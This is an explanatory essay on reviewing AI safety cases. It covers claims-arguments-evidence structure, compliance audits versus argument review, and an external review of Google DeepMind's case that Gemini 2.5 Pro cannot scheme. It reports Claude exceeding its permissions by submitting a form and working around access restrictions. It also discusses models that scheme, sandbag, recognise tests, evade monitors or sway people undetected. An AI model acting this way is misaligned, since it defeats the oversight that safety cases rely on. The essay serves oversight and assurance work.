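# Who can check an AI safety case: internal owners, external auditors and regulators

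## What a safety case is and who reads it

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, for systems such as nuclear plants, oil platforms and military equipment. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been moving towards the same practice, with encouragement from governments and researchers. They use safety cases to inform decisions such as whether to release a model or how much to let it do unsupervised. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that would profit from approval, so it matters who else can read it and how much of the evidence they can see.

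### The parts of a safety case

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests software with little supervision. Commonly, the agent proposes a change, automated tests run on it, and an engineer reads it before merging it into the live software that customers use. If the company lets the agent merge changes without the engineer, it widens the agent's *authority*, which means what an AI system may do without a person approving each step. The agent's ability to write code stays the same, but its mistakes now reach customers directly.

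*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites two accidents in which ordinary human organisations let a bad change through. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Privileged access to live systems and a failure of the usual controls were enough to cause both accidents, without malice or unusual skill.

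An agent may also exceed its authority. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. A safety case for the coding agent still has to cover what keeps the agent within its permissions as well as what it does with them.

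The company's case would start from a *claim*, for instance that the agent can merge changes to the billing service without human approval while the risk of a serious failure stays below a set limit. The *argument* breaks this into smaller claims that, if true, together establish it: the agent seldom writes a harmful change, automated checks stop nearly all of those it does write, and engineers can reverse the rest before they do much damage. Each smaller claim needs *evidence*. For the checks, the evidence might be a test in which engineers planted 200 harmful changes among ordinary ones and the checks stopped 194 (the figures are invented). The *assumptions* are what the argument needs but does not support with evidence, such as that the planted faults resemble those the agent would produce itself, and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The *scope* limits the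 case to this version of the agent, working on this one service without access to the code of the checks, so the case would not cover a newer model.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into nearly the same parts, but include assumptions under scope. They treat a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so the developer bears the burden of proof. A safety case has to explain why test results or good practices make the system safe enough, not just list them. Someone also has to define "safe enough". They give the example of a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths, but expect early AI safety cases to use looser, qualitative objectives.

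### Where the practice came from

Much of the older safety law consisted of specific rules, often passed in response to a particular accident. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) gives the example of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, where a broken engine beam blocked the only mineshaft in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required every seam to have at least two outlets. The rule is easy to understand and enforce, but it guards against only one kind of accident. Cullen observes that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding and are unlikely to repeat exactly.

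A safety case requires the company that runs a plant to look for possible accidents before they happen. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 a plant needs a licence, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official, traces in *Safety Cases* how the idea then spread after disasters. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. From 1984, British manufacturers using certain dangerous substances had to prepare a written safety report.

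The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, recommended a change in the law, and the regulator must now formally accept an installation's safety case before operations can lawfully go ahead. An operator that departs from the procedures in its own safety case can be prosecuted. Cullen calls this arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

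AI researchers borrowed their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-56 asks for "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Geoffrey Irving quoted those words in August 2024 in *Safety cases at AISI*, which set out the plans of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each tentatively included something similar in their policies for more capable models. Irving acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the methods it would rely on were still open research problems, and he proposed that researchers begin with sketches. Two months later Buhl and colleagues predicted that the first AI safety cases would rest on *inability*, meaning that the system could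 not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that this argument would stop working as models improved.

The closest thing to a safety case that a developer now publishes regularly is the *risk report*, which sets out the developer's assessment of its models' risks. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. They judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They did not call the report a safety case because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it fell below a level fixed in advance.

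Anthropic has since committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes its core argument in eight numbered claims and lists the argument's limitations. Only the first claim is about what the models cannot do. Most of the others are about harmful tendencies and the safeguards against them, which is roughly the shift that Buhl and colleagues expected.

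Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers have adopted much more than the name "safety case". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in established industries a safety case develops with the system, from early design to decommissioning, and influences the design. AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, after testing a finished model and failing to find a problem, and no one would accept that reasoning for an aircraft engine. The criticism seems largely fair, although Buhl and colleagues did recommend starting the case during development. Writing the case late also limits its reviewers, because someone who first sees it just before release can do little more than approve or reject it.

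### The readers and their decisions

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer produces the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and decision-makers receive it. In practice, the document is useful to other people too. For the coding agent, the readers would be:

| Reader | Decision taken on the strength of the case |
|---|---|
| Development team | Whether to ask for merge rights now, or to add safeguards and tests first |
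| Internal owner: the named person or body that answers for the risk | Whether the agent gets merge rights, and on what conditions |
| Internal audit: a function separate from the development team that reports to the board | Whether to assure the board that the controls in the case exist and work |
| External auditor: an outside body that checks safety claims or legal compliance using non-public material | Whether to support the company's conclusion, qualify it or dispute it |
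| Regulator | Whether to accept the case, demand changes or stop the activity, so far as the law allows |
| Public, including customers | Whether to rely on the software, and what to demand of the company and of lawmakers |

An evaluator, a body that tests models, does not necessarily read the safety case. The company may use test results as evidence in the case without showing the evaluator the argument it builds on them.

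Not all readers get the same text. Anthropic's chief executive approves the full risk report, while the public gets a version with some material removed. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic lets chosen outsiders see more than it can publish. Everyone else has to take much of the report on trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), credits the risk reports with increasing transparency but finds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

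### Why authors are poor judges of their own case

In the British tradition, the operator writes the safety case because the people who run a system know it best. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from writing it. While preparing its case, one offshore operator found excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this before any regulator had complained.

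The same closeness makes the team worse at judging the result, which Barrett and colleagues blame on confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Even an honest team that has set out to show that its agent is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous results in its favor. The engineers who planted the 200 faults may well have built the checks too, in which case they probably planted the kinds of fault they had already thought of. The company also wants merge rights for the agent because engineers' time is costly, and a team that has spent months on the project will be reluctant to report that it should wait. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, they deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

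If nobody challenges a safety case, it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a conclusion everyone had already reached. Wilkinson reports that some poor installations had safety cases that made conditions look better than they were, and that some well-managed installations submitted poor ones, so the quality of the document is a bad guide to the condition of the installation. Feakins and colleagues discuss a broader objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection is strongest when nobody reads the case critically after its author does. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

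### Argument review and compliance audit

"Independently checked" can mean two different things. In an *argument review*, the reader checks whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion. In a *compliance audit*, the reader checks whether the company did what is required by law or by its own framework, which is its company-wide policy for managing the risks of its models.

Suppose the framework of the company with the coding agent allows merge rights once the checks stop at least 95 per cent of planted faults. The checks stopped 194 out of 200, or 97 per cent, so an auditor would find full compliance. Suppose also that the agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and that one in 1,000 is seriously harmful. If 3 per cent of those get past the checks, about eleven harmful changes a year reach customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast the company's engineers notice and reverse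 them, and on how much harm each can do before then. Confirming that the company applied its 95 per cent rule does not answer that question. Buhl and colleagues argue more generally that a developer has to justify its framework as well as follow it, for example by explaining why a model that falls below a given capability threshold is safe enough to deploy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes both kinds of check. In an external review, outside experts comment publicly on the strength of a risk report's reasoning and on any key claims they dispute. Separately, about once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result from the annual check would be useful, but it would not show that the models are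 safe.

This gap has appeared in practice. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. An auditor working from a list of procedural commitments would have had no reason to check whether it did.

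However, compliance audits catch problems that argument reviews miss. The case for the coding agent fails if the checks do not run on every change, and a reader who studies only the reasoning will not find out. Wilkinson notes that inspectors quite often found an installation that did not match its safety case. A company can also judge the risk correctly but misjudge how its own rules apply. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A compliance auditor would have to investigate that possibility no matter how low the risk was.

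## How a reader separates established results from assumptions

A safety case contains some statements that any reader could confirm and others that only its authors believe, and it seldom makes clear which are which. An *established result* is a claim that follows, within stated limits, from evidence a reader can inspect. To find these results, a reader first identifies exactly what the company claims, then labels the kind of support behind each part of the argument and lists the ways it could fail. The reader then weighs the tests, argues the opposite side, and records any remaining doubts and when the conclusion expires. Much of this procedure comes from two safety engineers, Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International.

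### Claims, arguments and evidence

Since the 1990s, engineers have drawn safety arguments as trees. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), one of the standard notations, each claim is linked to an argument that explains why the subclaims or evidence below justify it, and the branches end in evidence. Authors who use the notation properly have to show which result supports which claim, and why.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter version of CAE. They allow only five kinds of step, and the case for the coding agent would need all of them:

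- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "The agent is safe enough to merge changes" becomes "the agent causes at most one serious failure a year", where a serious failure is a harmful change that stays live for more than an hour.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts: the agent seldom writes a harmful change, the automated checks stop nearly all of those, and engineers reverse the rest within the hour.
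- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for instance by moving from test tasks to live work.
- *Calculation* combines numbers, such as the rate of harmful changes and the share that the checks miss.
- *Evidence incorporation* turns a record, such as a test log, into a claim about what the record contains.

Assumptions are easiest to miss in the substitution steps. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), a longer report on the method, distinguishes a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful" and illustrates the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Damaged aircraft had come back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because every plane in the sample had survived, these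 figures measured where a plane could be hit and still get home, and the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. In the coding agent's case, "the agent completed 600 test tasks without writing a harmful change" is something measured. "The agent seldom writes a harmful change" is something useful, but it does not follow from the test result without a further reason.

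Many safety cases leave such steps *inductive*, meaning that the lower claims suggest the higher one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be *deductive* wherever possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. This usually requires an extra *side claim*. For the decomposition above, the side claim is that the three defences cover every route to a serious failure. Authors who cannot yet support a side claim can insert a placeholder to mark that something is missing. These additions replace a gap with a definite statement that the reader can challenge, though they don't make the agent any safer.

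Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to give *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. They accept that some doubts will always remain, provided that somebody has examined each one and knowingly accepted it. This standard is hard for an AI developer to meet. Engineers who write a case for an existing system have to discover why it is safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may be infeasible for machine learning systems because they lack the structure and design that could supply the reasons. A developer can test a trained model thoroughly and still not know why it behaved well.

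### Fixing the claim and labelling its support

Before looking at any evidence, the reader writes out the top claim in full, including the property, the system, the setting and the period it covers. For the coding agent, the claim might be that this version of the agent, merging changes to the billing service without human approval and without access to the code of the checks, will cause at most one serious failure in the next year. If two readers could disagree about whether a particular event had refuted the claim, the company has not yet defined it precisely enough. The reader takes particular care over how the claim describes the system, because an agent consists of a model together with its instructions, tools and stored memory, and a team may have tested the model with fewer of these than it will have in use.

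The reader then gives each supporting claim one of five labels, according to where the support comes from.

| Claim in the coding agent's case (invented) | Label | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed 600 test tasks in a row without writing a harmful change | Measured | Reads the logs and the scoring rules |
| It writes a harmful change in at most 0.5 per cent of such tasks, with 95 per cent confidence | Derived | Redoes the arithmetic and checks its conditions |
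| Firms with similar monitoring notice a faulty release within an hour | Cited | Reads the source and asks whether those firms are comparable |
| The three defences cover every route to a serious failure | Judged | Asks who judged this, and which routes they considered |
| The agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | Assumed | Asks what happens to the case if this is false |

Measured claims can count as established once the reader has seen the records. Derived claims can too, but only if all their inputs are established. A calculation with one assumed input is still an assumption. A cited claim depends on what the source supports, which is often a little less than it is cited for. A judged claim may well be correct, but the reader is trusting someone's judgment and should know whose.

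A long argument can also be weak even if each step is reassuring. If all the steps are deductive and the supporting claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each supporting claim to get the confidence in the top claim. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of each of ten such claims should therefore be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten are true.

### Looking for defeaters

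A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence may fail. Bloomfield and Rushby take two kinds from philosophy. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence is too weak or too remote to support the claim, such as the fact that the engineers planted only easy faults. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record that the agent caused an outage last month.

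The paper's worked example is a system that has "passed N tests", and its objections also apply to the 600 tasks. Almost any system will eventually pass 600 tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the claim has to be that the agent passed 600 in succession and that the team saw no failures outside that run. An agent that writes a harmful change once in every 200 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 600 without one. If the team ran 20 batches of 600 and reported only a clean one, the same agent would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one clean batch.

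The reader also needs to know how the team decided that a change was harmless. Engineers call the means of judging a test result the *oracle*. In the example, engineers had validated the oracle against the previous version of the system, but the requirements had since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without knowing more about the changes, a reader should give this evidence no weight. Many reviewers would have accepted it because it sounds thorough and the versions are similar.

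A defeater stays on the list until somebody shows that it is mistaken or changes the system or the case to deal with it. The authors should keep the answer in the case, since the next reader will probably have the same doubt. The number of resolved defeaters is an unreliable measure of how much confidence a case deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to score cases this way with a "Baconian probability", in which 7|10 means that the authors have resolved seven of ten defeaters. Confidence is supposed to rise with each one resolved, but the proposal does not define by how much. A case at 9|10 can be worse than one at 5|10 if its one remaining defeater is fatal, and authors could improve their score by adding trivial doubts and answering them.

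### What 600 clean tests establish

Suppose that the agent completed 600 test tasks in a row without a harmful change, that the oracle was sound and that no failures were left out. If the agent's true rate of harmful changes is *p* per task, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so 0.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. For any long run without failures, this bound is about three divided by the number of tests.

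A bound of 0.5 per cent still allows up to 50 harmful changes in 10,000 tasks, which the agent would complete in ten days at 1,000 changes a day. The earlier estimate that about eleven harmful changes a year would reach customers assumed a rate of one in 1,000. With only the 0.5 per cent bound, that number could be as high as 55. An agent with a rate of one in 1,000 would pass 600 tasks without a failure about 55 per cent of the time, so it would be hard to distinguish from a perfect agent using this test. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

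The 3 per cent miss rate is also an estimate, based on six misses among 200 planted faults. Its upper bound is nearly 6 per cent, and combining the two bounds gives more than 100 harmful changes a year. These figures are the limit of what the tests have ruled out, not predictions, and the agent may do much better. The company's claim of one serious failure a year therefore depends heavily on how quickly engineers notice and reverse mistakes.

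Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a record of *n* hours without failure, on its own, predicts only about a 50 per cent chance of another *n* hours without failure. By the same reasoning, after 600 clean tasks the odds are roughly even that the agent's next 600 will be clean, and it would finish those in less than a day.

This arithmetic holds only under two conditions. The first is that the test tasks resemble the real ones in kind and proportion, or, as reliability engineers put it, that the tests follow the *operational profile*. Suppose a tenth of the live work consists of changes to old, poorly documented code, and the team left such code out of the tests. The bound then does not cover that tenth. If the agent went wrong on one in 20 of those tasks, they would add 50 harmful changes in every 10,000. A reader can check this condition fairly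 easily by comparing the test set with a few weeks of real requests.

The other condition is that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in use, and comparing task lists can't show whether it does.

### How one assumption changes the value of a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than it would otherwise. To see what this possibility does to the evidence, the reader asks how likely a pass would be if the agent were safe, and how likely if it were unsafe. The ratio of the two is the *likelihood ratio*:

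P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

To update the odds that an agent is safe after it passes a test, a reader multiplies them by the ratio of a safe agent's chance of passing to an unsafe agent's chance. Suppose a safe agent passes 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 19, so a reader who started at even odds should now be 95 per cent sure that the agent is safe. If the unsafe agent instead passes 80 per cent of the time because it recognises the test, the ratio drops to about 1.19, and the reader's confidence should rise only from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent.

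| An unsafe agent passes | Likelihood ratio | A reader at 50% moves to | A reader at 90% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 19 | 95% | 99.4% |
| 80% of the time | 1.19 | 54% | 91.4% |

Both rows have the same test, logs and result. They differ only in the assumption about unsafe agents, which accounts for nearly all of the test's value.

The last column shows why Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how well it discriminates between the claim and its opposite, the *counterclaim*, rather than by how confident the reader ends up. A reader who ends up 91 per cent confident may feel reassured by the test, but was already 90 per cent confident before it. Their approach goes back to wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure divides the difference between the probabilities of the evidence under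 the claim and under the counterclaim by their sum, so strong evidence scores close to 1 and worthless evidence scores 0. On this measure, the test scores 0.90 under the favourable assumption and 0.09 under the other.

Running more tests of the same sort adds little, since an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone but expected if the claim is true. In practice, this means a different kind of evidence, which for the coding agent could be static analysis (examining code without running it) or the record of changes that engineers rejected when every change still needed their approval.

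Nobody knows the true value of the 80 per cent figure. Numbers of this sort are personal judgments, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not want a reviewer to use them as pass marks. They recommend "what if" experiments instead. For example, a pass can move a reader from even odds to 90 per cent confidence that an agent is safe only if an unsafe agent would pass no more than about one time in ten. The reader can then ask whether the company has given any reason to believe the rate is that low, which is easier than working out the true rate.

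There is good reason to be sceptical about calculating an overall confidence figure. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published proposals for doing it and, by altering the proposers' own examples, got implausible results from every one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this work and respond by assessing the logic of a case separately from the probabilities. They are still developing the numerical side, and their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offers a new method that they describe as simple, systematic and sound. Most readers of an AI safety case probably can't usefully do more with numbers than roughly compare how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false.

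### Counter-cases, residual doubt and expiry

A list of defeaters tends to follow the structure of the case, so it can miss what the case's writers never thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also having a different team write a *counter-case*, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. This team has the easier task, since it needs only one strong defeater. But if it works in complete isolation, it may raise objections unrelated to the original argument.

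A counter-case for the coding agent might focus on errors that nobody notices. Suppose the agent changes how the billing service rounds tax, and a small share of invoices come out slightly wrong. The automated checks pass because whoever wrote them did not think of the combination of tax rates that causes the error. Nothing crashes, so no alarm goes off. The first complaint arrives when customers reconcile their accounts at the end of the month. Engineers can reverse the code in minutes, but by then the company has sent thousands of wrong invoices. The company's evidence about fast reversal came from faulty releases that people noticed, so it does not apply to this kind of error.

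The company could compare invoices daily with an independent calculation, or bar the agent from changing invoice arithmetic. Doubts it cannot resolve are called *residual doubts*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, sorts these doubts by origin. Some concern the logic of the argument or the quality of the evidence. Others concern steps that are logically valid but do not hold where the company will use the system. The paper adds a category for doubts about the outside world, which the developer does not control, and suggests handling some of them by monitoring the system in use. For the billing service, a possible change in tax law would belong in this category.

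For each residual doubt, the case should state how likely the problem is, how bad it would be, and why the company accepts it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to finish by writing a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. For the coding agent, a reviewer might write that the company has established a bound of 0.5 per cent on tasks like those it tested, but has only assumed that the agent behaves the same way in live use. The reviewer might then support merge rights for everything except invoice arithmetic.

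The statement also needs an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner. These should include a new version of the model, new tools, a second service and a rewrite of the automated checks. The list should also include monitoring results that contradict the case, such as harmful changes arriving faster than the bound allows. Without these conditions, the company may keep relying on the case long after the agent it describes is no longer in use.

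### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues) follows most of these steps and appears to be the fullest published trial of Assurance 2.0 on an AI developer's own case. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, hiding its real abilities and objectives. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of scheming, and in May 2025 Google DeepMind published such an argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

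Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield, who designed the method, was among the authors, so a team without the designer's help might find the review harder.

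DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and how the company is using it. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, because the model did poorly on tasks designed as proxies for them.

The reviewers had trouble establishing exactly what the top claim was. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but in the text it claimed only that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper, and in a separate 2025 paper on its approach to safety, it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend that 2025 paper as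 the best account of the DeepMind safety team's overall vision. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The deployment setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. It also didn't say which teams would use the model, with which tools, or who would supervise it. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the deployed system, with eleven components that included memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Of these, DeepMind had tested only the language model.

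Barrett and colleagues next examined the support for DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had started from the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best human saboteurs to do so. It labelled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph that drew an analogy. They cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents as counterexamples, since neither involved concealment.

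CrowdStrike is a strong counter-example to the premise. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss of over $460 million falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas its argument was about deliberate sabotage. That reply does not answer the counter-examples, because a saboteur could submit the same sort of change and hope it got through the same way.

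The reviewers also checked the citations for situational awareness, which DeepMind had described as expert consensus. They found support for the idea that awareness matters and comes in degrees, but not for the claim that "basic" awareness is the minimum a model needs to do severe harm. One of the cited papers discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

The test results held up better, within limits. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative, one that required the model to cover its tracks and one that required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. Poor performance on a third, about strategic rule-breaking, could equally have come from bad planning. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not complete its task without editing a configuration file, so they were less varied than they looked.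 A model that knew a good deal about its situation could still fail all nine because it used tools badly or gave up early.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the kinds of awareness measured. Support was weak for the claims DeepMind needed, that the model lacked these abilities in deployment. The support weakened when DeepMind extended its conclusions from a model in a test to a model with memory, tools and colleagues.

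DeepMind had already raised half of the review's 20 defeaters, including the possibility that the model had noticed it was being tested or had *sandbagged* (deliberately performed below its ability). DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts, and the reviewers praised how explicit it had been. But it neither estimated the size of the remaining risks nor gave a reason for accepting them, so the case was unfinished by the standards of Assurance 2.0.

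The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, each aimed at something the argument could not do without:

- **Evaluations.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and a model that passes itself off as incapable produces the same scores as one that is incapable. The reviewers also argued that tests of outward behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes. Safety-critical industries often aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that showing a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.
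- **Human oversight.** DeepMind had assumed that people would supervise the model at least as well as they supervise employees. An AI can produce more work than anyone can read, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and reviewers get tired or come to trust it. In one of DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.
- **Reliance on testing the product.** DeepMind offered no evidence about the organisation around the model: how it controls updates, who can veto a deployment, or what stops a model from tampering with the software that tests it.

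These show that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would have caused it.

It is hard to say how much of this the method contributed. When the six reviewers pooled their notes from the first, unstructured reading, many of the problems were already apparent. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them, so expertise may have mattered more than notation. The structured work did produce the counter-cases, and it connected each objection to a particular claim so that a developer could answer it. Weighing the evidence was the least productive step. The two reviewers who did it said it made them look at the tests from different angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". They reported grades in words instead of probabilities because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

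Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy a model or had published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. If the paper was research, criticizing it for lacking a hazard log or a numerical risk target is unfair. The vague top claim and the gap between the tests and deployment would be weaknesses either way.

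DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it did not tie this period to any measurable condition. The reviewers thought this unsafe because developers work to improve planning and awareness of context, which make models more useful. The four months had ended well before the review appeared in April 2026. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks before spending months on the details. No public reply from DeepMind was known as of early December 2026.

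## Owners and auditors inside the company

A company's own staff can examine a safety case more closely than any outsider, because they can open the logs, question the engineers and watch the system at work. How much this helps depends on how the company divides four jobs: writing the case, owning the risk and answering for any harm the system does, challenging the case by looking for defeaters the writers missed, and deciding whether to refuse to give the system authority or take it away later.

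Suppose one engineering director's team writes the safety case for the coding agent, and the director approves it, checks it for mistakes and controls the merge rights. The director has also promised the chief executive that the agent will free up 40 engineers by the end of the quarter. With nobody else involved, the director could easily approve a weak case.

The company could instead make the head of billing the owner, since the billing department would have to refund the customers. A safety engineer from another department could challenge the case, with the right to hold up the decision until the team has answered. Without that right, the team might ignore even an excellent critique. Any engineer on call should be able to withdraw the merge rights at night without asking the owner, because the company would lose some working hours if the stop was unnecessary but would send out more wrong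 invoices if it came late.

### The three lines

Large companies commonly organise these jobs by the *three lines model* promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association. The operating teams run the product and manage its risks day to day. A separate risk function sets standards, monitors the operating teams and questions their judgments, but usually still answers to management. Internal audit checks whether both are doing their work and reports to the board.

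For the coding agent, the operating teams would run the tests and keep the automated checks working. The risk function would set the 95 per cent threshold, choose the planted faults instead of leaving that to the agent's own team, and check each month how quickly engineers reversed bad changes. Internal audit might take 300 merged changes at random and confirm that the checks ran on every one. It would also test the switch that withdraws merge rights and confirm that the board had seen the figures for bad months as well as good ones.

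Under this division, auditors would easily find out whether the company applied its 95 per cent rule, but the people best qualified to judge whether 95 per cent is high enough probably work in the risk function, which chose the number. The company therefore needs either auditors with unusual technical knowledge or a separate team whose job is to look for flaws in the argument.

The owner can check less of the safety case when the company bought the agent instead of building it. Suppose a retailer's head of billing is responsible for what a purchased agent does. The developer holds the test logs, the scoring rules and the record of failed runs, while the head of billing gets only a public summary of the model and whatever the sales contract promises. By the labels used earlier, the developer's main safety claims are at best "cited", and the retailer's internal auditors can't check them further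 because they have no right to enter the developer's offices.

The retailer can still plant faults in its own code to measure how many its checks stop, time how fast its engineers reverse a bad release, and keep the agent away from invoice arithmetic. But it cannot measure a change in the model from outside. If an update doubles the agent's rate of harmful changes, about 22 will reach customers each year instead of about 11, and the retailer may notice only when customers complain. A sensible owner would ask for a contract that requires notice of every new version, and would repeat the tests before restoring the agent's merge rights.

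### Four choices in setting up internal audit

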